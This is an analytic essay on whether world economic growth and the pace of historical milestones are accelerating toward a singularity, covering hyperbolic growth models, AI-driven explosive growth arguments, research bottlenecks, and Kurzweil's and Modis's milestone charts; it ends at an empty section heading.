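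Limited energy may once have held back growth in every country. Before coal, nearly all the energy people used came from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water helped, but no one could store their power or send it elsewhere. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, England got past this limit because expanding trade had pushed up wages and coal was unusually cheap there. This made it worth building machines that burned coal to save labour in England, but not in most other places. People then improved the machines, and other countries copied them.

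Coal didn't matter much until the nineteenth century, though, and growth had already picked up after 1500. Garfinkel attributes a good part of that earlier rise to trade and to potatoes and maize from the Americas, a one-time gain. This is plausible, but it means that the change around the industrial revolution had at least two causes, centuries apart, so it begins to look less like a single jump. Garfinkel doesn't insist on Hanson's neat exponentials, and thinks the most likely alternative to a smooth curve is that growth in each earlier era was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its rate.

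### Christiano and Roodman reply

Christiano accepted Garfinkel's criticism of the figures for the first millennium and a half CE but didn't think it changed much. If the world grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, growth must have sped up at some point before 1700, because the same rate since 10,000 BCE would imply about 13,000-fold growth before 1 CE, far more than anyone believes. But if the estimate for 1 CE is too low and the world only doubled between then and 1500, a constant rate implies about 100-fold growth over the earlier ten thousand years, which is close to the standard figures. Whether this period shows any acceleration therefore depends on the uncertain estimate for 1 CE.

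Outside that stretch, growth was much faster in farming societies than among hunters, and the best available data show it rising fairly steadily from 1500 to the twentieth century. Christiano thinks three exponentials fit those later centuries terribly, and that a model with so many adjustable constants ought to do better. He adds that people take the three-mode picture seriously mainly because historians talk about revolutions, and that the historians' evidence is not much better than the population figures. Garfinkel replied that there is no reason to expect a transition between two kinds of economy to look like a sum of exponentials while it is happening, especially for the whole world at once.

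The two sides partly agree about farming. Christiano grants that foraging and farming are different enough for growth to change quickly when farming overtakes foraging, which is roughly Hanson's plain sum. A contributor to *Phase transitions and AGI* also accepts a fairly clear break at farming but finds industry "more murky", since incomes in parts of Europe had been rising for centuries beforehand. The economic historian Anton Howes described how jumps and smooth growth can both be real. The first farmers to replace a plough with a tractor gain a lot, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm that wants a tractor has one. The gains from each invention level off in this way. If enough inventions come close together, their total looks like a smooth curve, and if they come far apart, it looks like stagnation.

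Roodman's main reply was that Garfinkel had often tested the wrong claim. If the growth rate is exactly proportional to size, *B*, the power in Roodman's equation, equals 1. But any *B* above 0 eventually sends the curve to infinity, though a smaller *B* takes longer, so evidence against *B* = 1 only counts against one speed of acceleration. Garfinkel agreed, and said he had started with the narrower claim and never fully rewritten the document for the broader one.

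Roodman also criticised how people compare these curves. Any curve will fit any history if the errors can be any size. If someone fitted world population with an S-curve that levels off in 1950 and attributed all the growth since then to error, the errors would all be on the same side, which is a sign that the curve is wrong. A fair comparison needs an explicit model of the errors, and Hanson's average of 1.8% doesn't come with one. Of the earlier papers he knew, Roodman thought only Kremer's had done this properly.

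Roodman's model has some trouble with the industrial revolution. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance of output being as high as it actually was in 1820. That result is mildly surprising and doesn't refute the model, but Roodman concluded that "growth accelerations may be best seen as episodic", and he put significant weight on the possibility that there will be no more episodes.

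Growth in jumps could still lead to a singularity. If each mode lasts nine doublings and is 150 times faster than the one before, industry lasts 57 years, the next mode about 20 weeks, the one after that 22 hours, and the next about nine minutes. Infinitely many modes would then fit into less than 58 years. If the jumps continue, the two pictures therefore differ less about the future than they appear to on a graph. Hanson didn't follow his pattern that far, because he expected physical limits to stop growth within a few decades of the next jump.

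Whether these accelerations will continue is hard to judge and depends on what one counts. Big accelerations are very rare per century, with only two in two million years. Christiano counts by doublings of output instead, and there have been roughly as many of those in the last two centuries as in the ten thousand years before. In the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, he points out that someone living when the economy doubled every 4,000 years could have predicted the date of the industrial revolution fairly well by guessing "a few doublings from now". The same guess today gives 20 to 80 years until the economy doubles every few years. But counting by doublings also gives more weight to the recent slowdown, and Christiano concedes that several decades of it should raise our estimate of the chance of stagnation. In the debate with Garfinkel, he summed up what he takes from history as "maybe,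 maybe not", which he thinks is enough to reject the common assumption that the future will be like the recent past.

Garfinkel's own outside view is similar. He thinks that if growth has jumped twice, the chance that it will jump again is above 50%. He gives no date, so the estimate could be right even if growth doesn't jump again for a thousand years.

### Growth at today's pace has to end

Karnofsky had relied on the smooth curve in his case for the importance of this century. In the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*, he says that explosive growth would still be plausible if growth had instead come in a series of modes. He thinks his arguments would be somewhat weaker, though, because there is no strong reason to expect modes to follow a pattern. His 2021 post *This Can't Go On* makes a separate argument about how long ordinary growth can last, which does not depend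 on either view.

Suppose the world economy grows by 2% a year, which is slower than it grows now. In 8,200 years, which is less time than has passed since farming began, it will be 1.02^8,200 times its present size, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰. Karnofsky compares this with the number of atoms in our galaxy, which is probably below 10⁷⁰. Each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy. People might come to value the same materials far more than we do, but it's hard to believe they could value them that much more.

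The argument shows that the industrial mode is temporary, but not what will replace it. If the growth rate halved every hundred years, the economy would level off at about 17 times its present size, far below the limit. If the economy instead began doubling every two weeks, it would reach the limit in nine years. A collapse would also end the industrial mode. Since 2% growth could continue for many centuries before the number of atoms constrained it, the argument doesn't imply that anything will change this century.

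Past slowdowns give less reason to expect faster growth than they seem to. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's plain-language account of his model, observes that earlier slowdowns each ended with a burst of innovation, such as the one during the European Enlightenment. But the modern era has had the fastest growth on record, so every slowdown before it was bound to be followed by faster growth at some point. A permanent slowdown would be the last one, so the record could not contain an earlier example.

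## Would superintelligence make growth speed up again?

Growth would probably speed up again if machines took over almost all the work of research and production, including the parts that are slow today. Many growth models imply this. Most disagreement is about whether machines will get that far, and how much a few remaining human tasks would limit growth. By mid-2026, US economic statistics showed no clear acceleration.

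The argument from superintelligence to faster growth doesn't need a curve fitted to the past. It has four premises:

1. Machines can do research, including research on how to build better machines.
2. Machines can be copied and run faster, so the amount of research can grow much faster than the number of people.
3. More research produces more ideas, including enough improvements to the machines to keep the process going.
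4. New ideas soon raise the output of the whole economy.

All four have to be true. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the conclusion about a 41% chance.

### From Good's machine to a growth model

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion. It would be the last invention we need to make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that is easily missed. *Technological Singularity*, a version of Vinge's 1993 essay, quotes Good's forecast that such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but Good's argument doesn't depend on the date.

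A bigger gap in Good's argument is that he doesn't specify how much better each machine would be. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, and each later gain is half the one before (5%, then 2.5%, and so on). Every machine still designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first, so an intelligence explosion would require gains that shrink more slowly or not at all.

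The economic version of the argument adds Good's machine to Kremer's loop between population and ideas, which broke when fertility fell. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that AI systems able to replace people in both production and research would restore the loop, because extra output could pay for more AI systems. He calls growth "explosive" if world output rises by more than 30% a year. In a shorter post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, he writes that the economy would then double every two or three years, compared with every 20 to 30 years since 1900.

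The number of workers limits what ordinary investment can do. If a factory keeps buying machines but hires nobody, the workers eventually can't operate any more of them, and another machine adds very little. A machine that needs no worker removes that limit. If an economy had only such machines, they produced goods worth 30% of their own value each year, and their owners reinvested half, the stock of machines would grow by 15% a year, ignoring wear and tear. It would double about every five years. Growth would stay at that rate if technology didn't change. If better technology doubled what each machine produces, growth would rise to 30% a year, so steady technical progress would make growth accelerate.

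Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, distinguish the effects of automating production from those of automating research. Automating production lets machines replicate themselves, which would raise the growth rate dramatically even without automated research. Automating research also lets them improve themselves. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes the takeoff to an economy's ability to increase the number of computers per person, but not the number of brains.

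Economists had not generally expected explosive growth. In the best survey Davidson found, every expert thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the organisers had shown them growth data only for the twentieth century and hadn't mentioned AI, and the experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. Davidson concluded that explosive growth this century is "plausible but far from certain". He also thought stagnation highly plausible, because a slowly growing population would supply fewer new researchers.

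### Can machines do research?

AI may not speed up growth if it can only reproduce the human work it learns from. Fisher and Severini report the economist Daron Acemoglu's worry that such systems would imitate people without making them more productive, in which case continual self-improvement would be an illusion. They also cite research on "model collapse", in which a model trained on its own output gets worse as errors build up.

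This objection is strongest where answers can't be checked easily. In mathematics, programming and games, a program can often test what a model produces and keep only what works. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, and became much stronger than the version that had learned from human games. Its own games were good training material because every game had a winner. A new theory of ageing has no such automatic test, and checking it may take years.

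Companies have started to measure how much AI research their own systems do. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders can't easily check whether the increase reflects better research or a loose definition of "leads".

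*Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (Exame, 2026) reports on a paper by more than twenty researchers. The researchers describe tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Even if that happens, a long-run speed-up in growth probably requires choosing good projects as well as finishing them.

### A century of progress in a decade

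A human scientist takes over twenty years to train, while a trained AI model can be copied as quickly as any other file. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse based their 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on this difference. They estimated that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. They argued that once the AI total matches the human one, the combined total would rise sharply, which could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less.

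Their estimate for AI combines growth in computing power with growth in how efficiently models use it. Neither measures research directly. Running ten times as many copies of a model produces ten times as much of whatever it was already doing, which doesn't help if its ideas were bad. The growth in computing power also depends on spending that can't keep multiplying for long, because it would soon exceed the size of the economy. Still, the gap between the two rates is so large that AI's rate could fall a long way and the argument would still hold. A fall would matter more if each new result needed much more research effort, and there is good evidence that it does.

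### Ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, compares the number of researchers with the progress they made. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Fisher and Severini report that research productivity across the whole economy may be halving about every 13 years. Progress has stayed roughly steady only because the number of researchers has kept growing.

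If research difficulty doubles with every 13 years of normal progress, a century of progress doubles it 7.7 times, making research about 200 times as hard. Achieving that progress in a decade would also require working ten times as fast, so research effort would have to reach roughly 2,000 times today's level by the end of the decade. No school system could produce that many scientists, but MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort is growing about twentyfold a year. At that pace, it would go from matching today's human effort to 2,000 times as much in about two and a half years.

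Roodman calls the conflict between falling research productivity and accelerating growth "somewhat more apparent than real". The machine economy described above shows why. Its machines double every five years even without better technology, and its machine researchers could too. That would more than offset the difficulty of research, which doubles every 13 years at the present pace. The additional researchers would improve technology, so the machines would multiply faster and supply still more researchers. In the twentieth century, by contrast, better technology didn't make people have more children, so research effort could grow only as schools and birth rates allowed.

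The 13-year figure is open to dispute. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) cites a critique by Alexey Guzey and colleagues, who found that Bloom's conclusion is sensitive to the choice of productivity measure. Even if the figure is right, growth could still accelerate if machines can build and run more machines without human help, though it would then matter more that they need no human help.

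### Thorstad on self-improvement

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines keep improving themselves, is an extraordinary claim that its defenders haven't supported with enough evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad thinks this is unlikely to hold for long, partly because good ideas become harder to find. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only roughly linear improvement in tasks such as playing chess or forecasting the weather.

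The last point depends on the scale. Chess strength is usually measured in Elo points, and every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Neither scale measures how much faster a machine does research, which is the quantity that has to keep growing.

A better question is how much more research each doubling of the machines' research ability requires. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. The improved machines then do research twice as fast. If the next doubling needs one and a half times as much research, it takes nine months, and the one after that takes less than seven. All the doublings together take

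1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 4 years

so the model goes to infinity after four years, which means that something it leaves out has to stop it before then. If each doubling needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes eighteen months and the tenth takes 38 years. The dividing line is a factor of two.

For computer chips the factor was much lower. Chip density doubled about every two years, so it doubled roughly twenty times as the number of researchers grew eighteenfold. Each doubling needed only about 15% more research than the one before. Thorstad cites chips as a case of ideas getting harder to find. The ideas did get harder to find, but by this test slowly enough to allow an explosion. However, doubling the number of transistors doesn't make a machine twice as good at research. If research ability grows much more slowly than computing power, as Thorstad suspects,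 the factor for research ability could easily be above two.

His criticism works well against anyone who treats the explosion as a logical consequence of Good's definition. But it doesn't show that the explosion won't happen. That depends on a number nobody knows very well, which may change as the easy improvements run out.

### Does productivity grow by addition?

Economists use the term total factor productivity for output that working hours and capital don't account for, and treat it as a rough measure of technology. Since the 1950s, their growth models have usually assumed that it grows by a percentage, so that a more advanced economy improves by larger amounts. Jones and his colleagues questioned this assumption and compared it with an additive model, in which productivity rises by the same amount each year.

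On the additive view of growth, US productivity has risen by a roughly constant amount each year since 1947. If its 1947 level is set to 1, the yearly gain is about 0.025. Growth was therefore 2.5% at the start, 1.25% after forty years, when productivity had doubled, and 1% after sixty. The first doubling took forty years and the next would take eighty, whereas in hyperbolic growth each doubling is shorter than the last. What economists call the productivity slowdown would then be the same yearly gain measured against a higher level of productivity.

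To test the two models, they used each to forecast US productivity ten years ahead, using only data available at the time. They initially gave the percentage model a 90% chance of being the better one. The evidence was inconclusive until the 1960s, but by the end of the data in 2022 it had shifted nearly all the probability to the additive model, whose average squared error was less than half as large. The additive model also did better in most of the 23 countries they examined, and productivity in Taiwan rose in nearly a straight line even during its economic miracle. The result for China was less clear because its productivity began rising strongly only around 1980.

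If new ideas only add to the stock of knowledge, the feedback loop in which ideas lead to more ideas is much weaker than Good's followers assume. Additive growth is probably the best recent evidence against a smooth acceleration. But the annual gain more than tripled between the early twentieth century and 1950, with a break around 1930, and earlier work by Philippon finds another break around 1830. Neither model could have forecast the break of the 1930s. An additive forecast made in 1925 would have matched the trend at the time but been far too low for 1960.

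The data also come from a world in which people did the research. If each researcher adds a fixed amount to productivity and machines multiply the number of researchers, the annual gain rises with them. The paper acknowledges that its model doesn't explain why adding many more researchers hasn't already had that effect. Until someone explains this, it's hard to be confident that adding many machine researchers would increase the annual gain.

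### The tasks that stay slow

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and a machine makes 90 of them instantaneous. The other 10 hours remain, so the whole job goes ten times faster and no more, however fast the machine becomes. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work speeds up by a factor *s*, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a machine takes over 90% of a job and does that part ten times faster, the whole job goes 5.3 times faster. Even an infinitely fast machine would make the job only ten times faster, because the remaining 10% would take as long as before. For the job to go a hundred times faster, the machine would have to take over at least 99% of the work.

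The share of work that stays slow therefore matters more than how intelligent the machine is. If a new drug takes one year to design and nine years to test in patients, designing it instantly would only cut the total from ten years to nine, because patients would still need time to get better or worse. A superintelligence might need fewer trials, since it would choose better drugs to test, but measuring a five-year survival rate would still take five years.

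The same arithmetic helps interpret Anthropic's 26%. If Claude reduced the time spent on that share of the work to zero and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require removing half of the work. Leading work is not the same as removing it, and Claude may also speed up the work it doesn't lead. Still, the estimate fits with what Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card, where it found no sustained twofold acceleration.

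A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, so bottlenecks need not mean business as usual. If it lasted, it would bring a century of progress in a decade. But if research gets harder at Bloom's rate, the speed-up from a one-off tenfold increase in research effort would fade. Research becomes ten times as hard after about 43 years' worth of normal progress, which the enlarged research force would complete in 17 years. The pace would then return to today's unless effort kept growing.

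Defenders of explosive growth also say that slow tasks won't stay slow. As removing a bottleneck becomes more valuable, firms spend more on getting round it, for example by simulating an experiment or building a robot to run it. This has often happened. The argument is less convincing for tasks that are slow for reasons outside the firm's control, such as waiting for a crop to grow. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists physical limits that AI itself could run into, including energy supply, the electricity grid, cooling and how small chips can get. Builders can ease most of these limits with enough money, but a power station takes years to build, and machines that might speed up construction would also need electricity.

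### Nordhaus's tests

Growth in the whole economy depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Nordhaus (2015) begins *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* by pointing out that faster computers needn't speed up growth, because people still need goods such as food that computing can't replace. When computing gets cheaper, firms buy more of it. If the elasticity is above 1, they buy so much more that computing takes a growing share of their spending. If it's below 1, that share shrinks, and growth eventually depends on whatever is still scarce.

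Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers, and capital that became 10% more productive each year. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart. Workers received an ever smaller share of income, but their wages also accelerated, rising 200% in year 80. He then looked for early signs of this in US data. The table's last column gives more recent readings from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which uses three of the tests from the 2021 published version of Nordhaus's paper.

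| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, 2015 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | No, it slowed slightly | Neutral |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes, but slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | No | Not tracked |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | Left out, as the direction is unclear |
| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | Yes, but slowly | Mild to strong evidence |
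| Wage growth speeds up | No | Not tracked |

In the simulation, growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income reached about 80%. The actual share was near 40% and had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace, it would reach 80% around 2100. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, though he called such projections primitive and thought part of the rise might reflect housing or measurement errors. In his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson read the results as rejecting four of the model's six predictions.

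He also noticed that innovation in the model never speeds up. Growth accelerates only because fast-improving capital replaces labour. The tests therefore provide little evidence about Good's loop, in which the rate of innovation itself changes. They also assume that the elasticity stays the same, so a sudden advance that let machines do most jobs would break the trend the tests rely on. A contributor to the forum thread *Are we approaching the singularity?* similarly complained that the method uses a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with very strong assumptions. Based on economic evidence of this kind, the contributor still put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but thought it could come soon.

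*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows how much the answer depends on the choice of model. In its model, using AI generates data that makes machines more productive, and more productive machines pay for more machines. Either process alone gives only finite growth, but together they can make output infinite. The model doesn't need an elasticity above 1 at the start, because better data eventually lets capital replace labour in each task. The result proves that such an economy is possible in theory, but real data may run out or lose value much sooner than the model allows.

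### The economy in 2026

On 1 July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated six of its twelve indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. The neutral indicators included growth in output, total factor productivity and output per hour. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

The two strong ratings look weaker given how the lab assigns them. It estimates each indicator's level in 2010 from the trend up to 2019, assumes the level stays flat from then on, and assesses how unusual the current value would be. An indicator that was already rising before 2019 gets a high rating just by continuing to rise. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing old trends. The lab chose this rule deliberately because it counts a persistent trend as evidence. That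 is reasonable for a slow transformation, but a trend that began before modern AI is limited evidence of AI's effects.

Some forecasters think AI is already raising productivity. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics noted that US information and communication firms had increased their output while cutting jobs, and concluded that AI was making "a large contribution to productivity growth" (Fortune, 2026). But *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, estimates that productivity across the US grew by about 1.9% in 2025, just below its long-run average of about 2% and well short of the internet boom.

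Figures for total output can also overstate AI's effect on growth. The economist Jason Furman estimated that spending on data centres and related capital accounted for roughly 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Building a data centre raises measured output straight away, even if the models it runs never produce useful research. Research by machines can lead to lasting growth only if other industries use the results, and the productivity figures in 2026 showed little sign of this happening on a large scale.

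## Are the turning points in these histories found or chosen?

Besides growth statistics, Kurzweil used a chart of major events to argue that history is accelerating. The events run from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, and each seems to follow the last more quickly. But people chose those events, and anyone who includes more detail about recent times will get much the same pattern whether or not history accelerated. The chart probably reflects some real acceleration, but we can't use it to predict when the next turning point will come.

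### What the chart plots

Kurzweil marks each event with a dot. Its horizontal position shows how long ago the event happened, and its height shows how much time passed before the next event on the list. Two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells, but only fourteen years separate the personal computer from the Web. Both scales are logarithmic, with each step multiplying the number of years by ten, so a billion years and a decade fit on the same graph. The dots fall close to a straight line that runs down toward the present.

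Kurzweil expected readers to suspect his choice of events, so he printed a second chart that combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The dots were more scattered but followed the same line. A third chart showed 28 "canonical milestones", which Theodore Modis had made by grouping similar events from different lists. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) says that a central graph in Kurzweil's book displays data that Modis had "painstakingly collected" for his own publications, and from which he had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion.

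### How choosing events can produce the line

Suppose someone picks events from 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each gap is nine-tenths of the older event's age, so plotting the gaps against the events' ages on logarithmic axes gives a straight line, and the gaps shrink toward zero at the present. If someone had made the same kind of list in 1500, the line would be just as straight, but the gaps would shrink toward zero in 1500.

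People naturally favor recent events because they know and care more about the recent past. Modis raises this problem himself. A woman told him he should have included Facebook, which she thought was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone in a thousand years would know what Facebook was. He suggests that fading memory alone would explain why milestones seem to crowd together near the present.

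Not every list produces the line, though. If someone chose one event from each of the last ten millennia, at equal intervals, the dots would form a flat row. The sloping line therefore shows that the list-makers thought important events came at irregular intervals, but not whether they were right. Other evidence suggests they were partly right. Stone hand axes changed little over hundreds of thousands of years, and the lists aren't missing a Stone Age invention as important as the steam engine.

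One way to test a predicted date is to ask what people would have predicted earlier. Von Foerster's group claimed that Charlemagne's forecast, based on their population curve, would have been within 300 years of the correct date. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) seem to misread this claim. They say that Charlemagne, with data up to 800 CE, would have put the singularity 300 years ahead, while Napoleon would have put it only 30 years ahead. If that were right, it would be a good illustration of a date that stays just ahead of the observer.

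We can run the test on Modis's milestones instead. He dates the first cities to about 9000 BCE, the wheel and writing to 2900 BCE, democracy and the Buddha to 440 BCE, and the invention of zero to 560 CE. The gaps are roughly 6,100, 2,500 and 1,000 years, each about 40% as long as the one before. If someone in 560 had expected that to continue, all the remaining gaps together would have come to

1,000 × (0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + …) ≈ 670 years

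so infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 1230. In fact the next one on the list, the Renaissance, took 900 years. The same calculation in 1900, using the three gaps before that date, gives a singularity around 1970. Three gaps are very little to go on, but the predicted date moved by more than seven centuries when the observer did.

Fitting one curve to the entire history of life hides this problem. The first stone tools on Modis's list are 2.2 million years old, so moving the final date by 500 years changes the time between the tools and that date by only about 0.02%. The final date therefore depends almost entirely on the last few events, whose importance is also the hardest to judge.

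### How independent were the lists?

Kurzweil's main reply is that the acceleration doesn't depend on his own selection, because lists made by different people with different criteria also show it. That answers the charge that he picked events to suit himself. But combining lists only cancels out biases that differ from one list-maker to another. If they all know the last few centuries best, the combined list will over-represent those centuries too.

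The lists were also not fully independent. Kurzweil's fifteen include two labelled "Modis 2002" and "Modis 2003". Modis says only twelve of the fifteen timelines he used were independent. The biochemist Paul Boyer had sent him a list without dates, so Modis added the dates himself. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and one came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the twentieth century with its own dates.

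Modis combined these lists into 302 events and sorted them into time bins that are wider for older events. He then took one milestone from each cluster. This makes the results look more like an acceleration, because two events 5,000 years apart can be separate milestones if they are recent but will probably merge into one if they happened millions of years ago.

The curve in these histories keeps its overall shape even when events on it trade places. Modis's 2012 table dates the emergence of *Homo sapiens* to 555,000 years ago and the domestication of fire to 325,000 years ago. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) puts fire first, 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* 300,000 years ago. Bellina and colleagues copied the older list but swapped the dates of farming and of techniques for starting fire. The curve's shape therefore probably depends more on how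 people space events than on what happened, though a defender could call its stability robustness.

### A curve that runs out in the 2020s

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a separate list of twenty turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, re-analysed the events in Kurzweil's book in a similar way. As Bellina and colleagues report, the two series fit these equations, where *t* is the calendar year:

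Modis–Kurzweil list: milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*)

Panov's list: milestones per year = 1.886 / (2027 − *t*)

On both curves, the wait for the next milestone is about half the time left before the final date. The first curve gives a wait of about 500 years in 1000 CE, 63 years in 1900, 14 years in 2000 and 18 months in 2026.

Since milestones can't arrive infinitely fast, Panov and Korotayev interpret the final date as a point of slowdown and the curve as a sign that the long acceleration is about to end. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) describes a separate cosmic pattern in which development slowed for a few billion years. That is awkward for Kurzweil, who extends his law of acceleration back to the beginning of the universe.

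The two lists point to 2027 and 2029, but this agreement is less impressive than it first seems because the lists overlap a great deal. Both include the Cambrian explosion, stone tools, farming and writing. They differ most revealingly at the end, where each list has a development its authors had recently lived through. Panov, who works in Moscow, finishes with the collapse of the Communist bloc, while Modis and Kurzweil finish with the Internet.

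Bellina and colleagues refitted the two series and got 2058 ± 18 years for the first and 2016 ± 3 years for the second. Part of the difference seems to come from a mistake. Modis gave his dates as years before 2000, but Bellina and colleagues treated them as years before 2020, which moves the Internet milestone from 1995 to 2015. Correcting this would change 2058 to about 2038. The two dates would still be more than twenty years apart, and the earlier one had passed before the paper appeared.

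Their paper also suggests why milestones might accelerate. New things often come from combining existing ones, and the number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of things to combine, so each milestone would arrive sooner than the last. But the model leaves out scarce resources and anything else that could slow the process, so they argue that its final date has almost nothing to do with when a slowdown will happen. This seems right, and it weakens Korotayev's interpretation as much as Kurzweil's, because the equation has to fail by its final date but could have failed decades earlier.

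They also argue that the infinity comes from treating separate events as a smooth flow, but their step-by-step version still leads to one. It forecasts milestones in 2045 and 2065, the second of them after the 2058 date they give for the singularity. The gaps between milestones are 45, 30 and 20 years, each about two-thirds of the last. If the calculation continues in the same way, infinitely many milestones arrive by about 2103.

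### Modis against Kurzweil

Modis thinks the crowding of milestones is the first half of an S-curve. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that his data can support either this or a run-up to a singularity. The two are hard to distinguish because growth on an S-curve is nearly exponential at first. Modis calculates that an S-curve reaches about 13% of its ceiling before it differs from the matching exponential by 15%.

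To fit a curve, Modis needed to give each milestone a size. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brought multiplied by the time until the next milestone, then assumed that all his milestones were equally important:

change = constant / years until the next milestone

A shorter gap therefore means a bigger change by definition. On his 2012 dates, the milestone that combines DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy brought 2.7 times as much change as the industrial revolution, only because the next milestone came 45 years later, while the one after the industrial revolution came 123 years later. It's odd that the size of the industrial revolution should depend on how soon after it somebody places the next turning point.

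The two interpretations at least make different predictions. In 2012, Modis calculated that the S-curve put the next milestone in 2033. The exponential put it in 2009, with others in 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 there would be one every six days, and less than a year later change would be infinite. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis returned to the question with twenty more years of data and said that none of the milestones due by then had appeared. That is good evidence against the exponential if we trust his judgement of what counts as a milestone, but someone else might have nominated the smartphone or gene editing.

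*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts AI as the next milestone and dates it to 2023, 28 years after the Internet. The S-curve had implied a gap of 38 years and the exponential 14, so neither forecast was good, though the S-curve came slightly closer. Modis emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates for the new study, but he credits only two with new suggestions, of one or two events each. ChatGPT supplied another 25 events, which he checked and edited.

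Modis argues in his 2026 paper that the complexity of society may now be at its peak, and that another cluster of milestones is due around 2050. The slowdown is still a forecast, because the 28 years between the Internet and AI are the shortest gap in his table. He says that milestones before the Renaissance hardly affect where the curve peaks. That leaves about five gaps to determine the peak of a curve with three adjustable constants. He calls the method approximate and regards it as a rough indicator.

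The S-curve has a problem similar to that of Kurzweil's straight line. The line reaches infinity near the time it was drawn, and the curve's fastest change also falls near the time it was drawn, so we should be suspicious of both. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) fits an S-curve to the history of the universe that is 50.1% complete in 1990. An earlier paper by Modis concluded from a similar fit that the baby boomers were living through the fastest change in cosmic history, and that the universe had roughly another 15 billion years to go.

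Modis has had some success with S-curves for ordinary trends. He fitted one to US AIDS deaths up to 1988, when some forecasts were catastrophic, and correctly predicted that AIDS deaths would level off at a little over 2% of all deaths. But in 2005 he argued that the "Internet rush" was over, and in 2012 he still maintained that US Internet use had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, though it later passed 90%.

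Modis was wrong about the ceiling on Internet users, though he had partly allowed for this by saying that a new S-curve might begin after about a decade of slow growth. But if a new curve can start whenever an old one levels off, Modis is close to agreeing with Kurzweil, who thinks technology advances through a series of such curves. Modis answers that the series as a whole also follows an S-curve. Their disagreement is therefore about a ceiling on technology in general, which is much harder to estimate than a ceiling on Internet users.

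He also tried to estimate the general ceiling, arguing that a trend can't seriously affect society until it has reached about a tenth of its final size, so a trend that already matters has at most about fourteenfold growth left. But computing was already important in 2005, when Kurzweil's book came out, and the computing power a dollar buys has since grown much more than fourteenfold.

### A singularity in the nineteenth century

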